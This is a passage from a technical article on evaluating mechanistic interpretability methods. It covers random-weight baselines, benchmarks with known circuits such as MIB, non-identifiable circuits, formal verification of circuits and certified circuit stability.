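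The random comparison may have been too easy a test in the Gemma models, whose EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. At the median reuse, a task circuit would have about 20 components, leaving only six or seven MLP blocks for the random set. A random set of the same size would have to consist mostly of single attention heads, which are likely to matter less.

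Addition was the only task whose circuit had a part clearly specific to that task. Li and Subramani compared the addition circuit with each of the other tasks' circuits, using only components that appeared on every example. Ablating the components that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Explanations of random networks

Comparing the chosen components with random sets tests whether they matter more than others in the same network. The whole method can also be tested by applying it to an untrained network. Neuroscientists did something similar in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

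Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar results from neural networks with random weights. Earlier studies had found plausible explanations in such networks with five kinds of method:

- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output most
- probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations
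- sparse autoencoders
- circuit discovery
- causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the variables of a proposed algorithm

A network with random weights can still preserve information about its input, so a probe may find that information in its activations even though the network has never learned to use it.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on many randomised copies of the network. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculates

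$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

where *B* is the number of random networks. They tried this on three probing tasks with 20 random networks each. When they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the locations of places, they randomised the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained embeddings, and the model's final layers still did better than the random ones.

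With 20 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, *p* rises to 0.095. The negative result for film reviews is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers add nothing. Testing twelve layers, with a correction for the number of tests, would require at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass at the 5% level.

These experiments cover only probes. The test is harder to apply to circuits because a random network doesn't perform the task. Ablating everything may barely change the metric, which leaves the denominator of the faithfulness formula close to zero and lets the score take almost any value. Méloux and colleagues also regard the test as a very low bar. It can reveal that a method finds structure where training put none, but a method that passes may still find the wrong circuit.

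### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers who know the right circuit in advance can measure a method's errors directly, just as developers test profilers by planting extra work in a program. Tracr allows this by compiling a written program into the weights of a transformer. It produced the tiny network that Miller and colleagues examined, which computes the share of characters that are "x". Compiled weights can differ greatly from trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may not work on ordinary models. InterpBench instead provides networks trained to follow a given program.

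Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind with a known circuit for IOI. They score each attribution method by the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, a measure called AUROC. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these results alongside a faithfulness measure for ordinary GPT-2 small, on which lower is better:

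| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance from full faithfulness, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, average replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, counterfactual replacements | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The two columns rank the methods differently. EAP with average replacements came second at finding the known circuit but produced much less faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, perhaps partly because the faithfulness test used counterfactual replacements. The known circuit comes from a single model, and the AUROC for random scores was 0.06 away from the expected 0.5, so small differences in AUROC may be due to chance. Still, the comparison does not support assuming that the method with the most faithful circuits is the best at finding the true one.

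### The localisation benchmarks

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on IOI, arithmetic, colour questions and science questions in four ordinary language models. Each method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on. Two scores summarise how faithful these circuits are:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

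Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that support the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the faithfulness measure in the previous table. It measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, including the effects of the model's harmful components, so zero is best.

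Large circuits dominate both scores, because half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% on would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than nearly all the published scores. In GPT-2 small, even 1% is about 325 edges, more than most people could follow. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method finds small, readable circuits.

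Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were attribution methods and *mask optimisation*, which uses training to learn which components to keep. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition on the same benchmark, then received eight new methods from three teams for finding circuits. The following table gives CPR for the three combinations of task and model on which all the listed methods have results:

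| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Edges with a stable sign | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on all three. It averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and a mask-optimisation method that starts from the EAP-IG scores. The "stable sign" method repeatedly resampled the training data, discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign, and chose the circuit from the remaining edges by integer programming. Arad and colleagues single out its CMD scores as especially strong, but on colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP.

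The top row is direct evidence that measuring individual effects accurately is not enough. Exact patching did better than EAP on IOI, so accuracy helped there, but it did worse than EAP-IG in both Qwen tests, even though EAP-IG only approximates effects. One likely reason is that EAP-IG scores include some of the interactions that patching one edge at a time misses.

A method's CPR and CMD do not always describe the same circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the hybrid ensemble has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. If the faithfulness of a series of circuits averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.43, so the two scores must come from different selections of edges. A researcher therefore cannot assume that one selection will both support the right answer and match the model.

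### Locating a mechanism and changing it

A circuit that causes a behaviour may not be the best place to change it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this for facts using causal tracing, the form of patching that adds noise to a prompt and then restores clean activations. The layers where tracing located a fact did not predict where editing the weights worked best.

The tracing could still be correct, because it finds where information passes in the existing model, while editing requires a place that can override the answer without disturbing anything else. Suppose layer 5 of a model adds 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" on prompts about the Eiffel Tower, while layer 8 adds nothing. Patching would correctly measure layer 8's effect as zero. But an editor could change layer 8 so that it subtracts 6 on those prompts, and the model would answer "Rome".

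The overlap that Li and Subramani found makes the second requirement hard to meet. If many tasks rely on the same MLP blocks, editing one of those blocks to change a fact may affect other behaviours. They point out that this problem applies less to methods that alter one direction in the activations instead of a whole component.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where locating components did help to change a behaviour. The researchers gave seven language models with up to 7 billion parameters short pieces of code that needed one to four closing parentheses. Every model was always correct when the code needed one or two, but the GPT-2 models never produced four correctly.

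Rai and colleagues used a form of direct logit attribution to see which of the four answers each component favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head favoured the right answer almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. They ranked components by how reliably each one favoured the right answer across the four cases, then multiplied the outputs of the best ones by 1.1 to 2. This raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100% without reducing their general coding ability. On an arithmetic task, gains reached about 20%.

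Their ranking worked as a guide because it measured each component's direct contribution to the right answer, which the intervention then used. It did not measure which components caused the wrong answers. Rai and colleagues conclude that unreliable components had outweighed the reliable ones. The improvement fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since strengthening a correct signal can fix an error whatever caused it.

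### Several circuits can pass the same tests

The invented network with components A, B and C already had three circuits that passed both tests. A toy network in Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, has many more. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and its six components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

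The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always $x_2$.

The circuit {$v_1$} gives the same output as the full network on every input. So does {$v_2$, $v_4$}, because $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$, but the two circuits share no components. Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 reproduce the network's output perfectly. All 16 also pass the necessity test, because ablating any of these sets leaves components whose outputs cancel to 0.

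Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if even unlimited data would not determine its value. Méloux and colleagues argue that many common interpretability questions have this problem. The effect of a fully specified patch is identifiable, because running the patched model gives one answer. More prompts would reduce the error in that effect, but they would not establish that the patched component is *the* location of a mechanism if another component could do the same job.

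Preferring small circuits reduces the number of candidates, but "smallest" has several meanings. A search that removes one component at a time stops at {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$}, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves {$v_1$}, which works. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish circuits that break when they lose any single component, circuits that break when they lose any group of components, and the smallest working circuits of all. In this example, {$v_1$} is the only smallest working circuit, while in the network with A, B and C, two circuits tie for smallest.

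Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of explanations that fit the data, with a measure of uncertainty. They also note that richer tests can rule out candidate explanations. For example, ablating $v_1$ in the full toy network would change the output from $x_2$ to 0 on every input. The circuit {$v_1$} predicts this, but {$v_2$, $v_4$} predicts no change. The test favours {$v_1$} only if the explanation has to cover interventions as well as normal operation, and ablating $v_2$ would favour {$v_2$, $v_4$} in the same way.

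### Proving that a circuit works over a whole region

Even a faithful circuit has normally passed only on the inputs that the researcher tried. Hadad and colleagues replace these checks with a proof that covers every input in a continuous region. For a tolerance δ, they require

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ the circuit. The region consists of all images that differ from a few chosen ones by no more than a small amount.

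To check this, they join the network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then uses ranges of values, instead of single inputs, to calculate limits on how far the two outputs can differ. For example, suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron computes 2*x* − 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. The neuron's output must lie between 0 and 0.2. If the circuit replaces this output with zero, the error at that neuron is at most 0.2 for every input in the range.

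Hadad and colleagues removed components one by one, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passed. They did this once with sampled checks and once with the verifier, on four small image networks:

| Dataset | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average time with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
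| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

All the verified circuits held over the region, while most of the sampled ones did not. The sampled searches took less than a second. Each search used a batch of only three images, so a more thorough sampled check might have caught more failures.

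The replacement values raise the same problem, since a circuit that works when the other components are set to zero may fail when they are set to slightly different values. Hadad and colleagues therefore also verified circuits against every value that the excluded components can take over a region of inputs. Depending on the dataset, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average replacements passed. The verified circuits for CIFAR-10 kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network.

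Verification can also help find the smallest circuit. In the network with A, B and C, removing A stops the behaviour, and so does removing B and C together. Every sufficient circuit must therefore contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate a lower limit on circuit size.

The argument requires that adding components never breaks a working circuit. The paper proves this under certain conditions, including that any mixture of activations from two inputs also counts as possible. Natural activations often fail this condition, as Grant and colleagues' disc example showed, so the proof may have to cover states that no input produces.

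The largest network in these experiments had 72 filters, and current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The verifier's guarantees also cover only small changes to particular images, not every picture of a traffic sign.

### Certifying stability instead

Anani and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that works on larger models, including GPT-2 small. They certify that a component would stay in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset, but they do not prove that the circuit behaves like the model.

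Their method deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs an ordinary circuit search on what remains, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if the share of searches that select it is above a threshold τ, and excludes it if the share that leave it out is above τ. Otherwise it makes no decision. With a chosen level of confidence, the decisions it does make stay the same after up to *r* additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

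$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.9, *r* is 5. With $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.5, it is 0. Certifying even five changes therefore means running each search on about a tenth of the data.

On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. For image classifiers, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images rose by up to 56%. These improvements suggest that the unstable components were often specific to the dataset. The certificate covers only stability, so the method will also certify any mistake that the underlying search makes on nearly every subset of the data.
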